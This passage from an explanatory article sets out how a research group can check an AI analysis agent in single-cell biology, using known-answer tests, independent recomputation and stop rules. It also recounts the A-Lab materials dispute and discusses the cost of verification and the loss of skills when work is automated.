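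In the second test, the analyst plants two faults. One is a swap of the labels on a man's sample and a woman's, which the agent could notice from the activity of genes on the Y chromosome. The other is a gene list from the wrong version of the reference genome, the standard sequence that researchers use to identify genes. Auslander names mislabelled samples and inconsistent reference genomes among the common failures in this field. The agent passes if it reports both faults before continuing.

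In the third test, the analyst divides the patients into two made-up groups, each with six people in a flare-up and six in remission. Any difference between these groups is due to chance, so the agent should report few or no differences after correcting for the thousands of genes it has tested.

This last test can expose a serious mistake that produces no error message. Cells from one patient resemble each other, so an agent that treats all 120,000 cells as independent will be far too confident. Statisticians estimate the problem with the design effect:

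D = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of cells per patient and r is the correlation between cells from the same patient. With 5,000 cells and a correlation of only 0.01, D is about 51. The 120,000 cells then contain about as much information as 2,350 independent ones, and the agent may report many differences between two groups that don't really differ.

Sharpton and colleagues advise that if a prompt fails on a case with a known answer, nobody should trust it on cases they can't check. Passing three such tests proves much less, because an unreliable agent can pass by luck. A research group should therefore use these tests to reject bad tools, and keep checking the ones that pass.

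#### Checking the analysis

The agent first presents its plan. Before anyone sees a result, the analyst approves how the agent will match samples to patients, which cells it will discard and which statistical test it will use. The agent can read permitted files and draw plots without approval. The raw data are in a folder it can't change, and patients' names are stored where it can't access them.

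When the agent recommends a gene, the doctoral student recomputes the result from the raw counts without looking at the agent's code or figures. The student does the same for five other genes chosen at random, because agents and checkers may both take more care over the most prominent result. If an error affects 20 per cent of genes, the chance that the random sample includes at least one affected gene is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. If it affects one gene in 100, the chance is about 5 per cent. The sample can therefore catch widespread faults, such as a swapped label, but will usually miss an isolated one.

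If nobody in the group is confident about the statistics, an outside statistician should review the method. A colleague with no stake in the gene should sign off the experiment alongside the biologist.

#### Keeping records and stopping the work

The group should keep the complete trace in case it has to investigate something, along with a short decision record of the kind Trattner proposes. It can also use that record to answer the four questions Sharpton and colleagues expect researchers to face: which models they used, for what purpose, how they verified the output, and what human judgement they applied.

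Anyone in the group can stop the work, and certain events stop it automatically. These include a mismatch between a sample and a patient, an attempt to open a forbidden folder, and a recomputed value that differs from the agent's by more than an agreed margin. To restart, the biologist has to answer the objection in writing and get someone outside the project to agree, so that no one can dismiss an objection by rank alone.

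### The A-Lab dispute

Recomputing the numbers may not be enough to check a physical experiment, because people can disagree about what the machine made. This happened with the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The A-Lab mixes and heats powders to make solid materials that computer models predict will be stable. It then identifies the products by X-ray diffraction, which records the pattern of X-rays scattered by a material's atoms.

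Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues presented the A-Lab in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Nature, November 2023). According to the abstract, the laboratory made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Software planned the experiments and interpreted the diffraction patterns.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon challenged the results in posts on the social network X. In March 2024, Leeman, Liu, Palgrave and colleagues argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials. The A-Lab was trying to make ordered compounds, in which each kind of atom has its own positions in the crystal, like the two colours on a chessboard. The critics thought it had often made a disordered version, in which different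 kinds of atom share the same positions at random. The two versions can give very similar diffraction patterns, so automated analysis may mistake the disordered version for the expected one.

In a 2026 *Author Correction* in Nature, Szymanski and colleagues report that they reanalysed the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes. Diffraction alone was inconclusive for the other four. They had removed the forty-first compound because it had mistakenly been in the training data. If that compound is also removed from the list of targets, the success rate falls from 71 per cent (41 of 58) to 63 per cent (36 of 57).

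The team also corrected the impression that the materials were new to science. It says it meant they were new to the prediction platform, and the paper's title now has "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

The correction supports much of the A-Lab's work, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. But the critics had doubted far more than four of the identifications, so the two sides still seem to interpret similar evidence very differently. A second kind of measurement that could show where each type of atom sits would probably do more to resolve the disagreement than reanalysing the same patterns.

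A laboratory of this kind could have prevented much of the dispute with checks like the biologist's. A specialist could have approved each diffraction pattern before anyone counted it as a success. Someone could also have searched for known disordered versions of the target compounds, and comparing the targets with the training data would have caught the compound that the team later removed. These checks would have slowed the work, but the robots ran for 17 days and the correction came more than two years after the paper.

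### The cost of checking

Checking takes effort as well as time. In *The impact of AI service quality on researchers' work wellbeing*, Liu and Liu (2026) surveyed 439 researchers in mainland China about their "cognitive verification load", the mental effort of checking and correcting AI output. Those with a heavier load tended to report lower wellbeing at work. The correlation was −0.29, so differences in load account for about 8 per cent (0.29²) of the variation in wellbeing. Liu and Liu describe the average load as relatively low.

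The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show that checking makes researchers unhappy. People who are already exhausted may find the same checks more tiring. Liu and Liu also recruited through their own networks and asked participants to pass the questionnaire on, so the sample may not represent researchers in China, let alone elsewhere.

In Liu and Liu's survey, researchers who thought their AI tools were good reported a lighter load, but only if they had at least moderate trust in AI. Liu and Liu see trust as necessary for a good tool to reduce the load. But people who trust a tool may also feel less burdened because they check less, and the survey didn't measure how many errors anyone caught. A laboratory that tried to reduce the load by encouraging trust could end up with more automation bias. It would be safer to make each check easier, for example with links to the exact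 source of a number.

The biologist's group can use its log to find out whether the protocol is worth the time. If the agent saves 40 hours on each analysis and the checks take 16, the group still saves 24 hours. If a useless experiment would waste 400 hours, preventing one such experiment in every 25 analyses would save as much time as the checks take (400 / 25 = 16 hours per analysis). A quick look is enough for a rough plot that nobody will use outside a group meeting.

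### Who will be able to check in ten years?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work can make the people who operate a system both more important and less capable. They only have to step in when something goes badly wrong, but they no longer do the routine work that used to teach them how to handle such failures.

Giorgino applies this argument to heads of laboratories, who may lose touch with methods, code and data if they habitually delegate the work. Da Silva and colleagues apply it to robotic laboratories, where young scientists may never learn how a pipette feels when something is wrong. *The uncritical adoption of AI in science is alarming*, a 2026 comment in Nature, warns that automation can make it harder to acquire skills and expertise. If these warnings are right, laboratories that rely on experienced checkers today may struggle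 to replace them.

Many of Gautam and Choi's participants knew how to find and judge papers without AI, which probably helped them notice poor results. A student who has used AI from the first day may be less able to do this. The argument is plausible, but the authors who make it are mostly reasoning from experience and from other fields, and Giorgino says that his views need empirical evaluation. A good test would follow trainees who learn with agents and trainees who learn without them, and later compare how well the two groups find errors.

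Laboratories can reserve some tasks for learning without waiting for such a study. One early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. A supervisor can make the same choice for a trainee, using Giorgino's distinction between production and learning. For instance, a student could use an agent to reformat 50 files but do their first analysis of cell data by hand.

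Science has always dropped old skills, and few researchers now do long calculations on paper, so laboratories have good reason to be selective about which skills they keep. Auslander is happy for researchers to use a chatbot to recall the syntax of a programming language once they have decided what the code should do. A laboratory can probably manage without people who can write plotting commands from memory, but to check the agent it needs people who can see that 5,000 cells from one patient aren't 5,000 independent observations.

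Learning tasks are also slow. If a supervisor responds to AI by expecting twice as many papers, students will have little time to do anything by hand, whatever the laboratory's policy. The biologist's protocol partly avoids this conflict because the student's recomputation is a necessary check as well as practice. But repeating a calculation for six genes won't teach students how to choose a question or recover from a failed approach. They also need to take a small project from raw data to a conclusion by themselves.

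The group could also give its known-answer tests to students before they start signing off an agent's work. The analyst would ask each student to analyse the dataset with the swapped labels and the one with nothing to find, both without AI. A student who misses the faults needs more practice before checking the agent alone.
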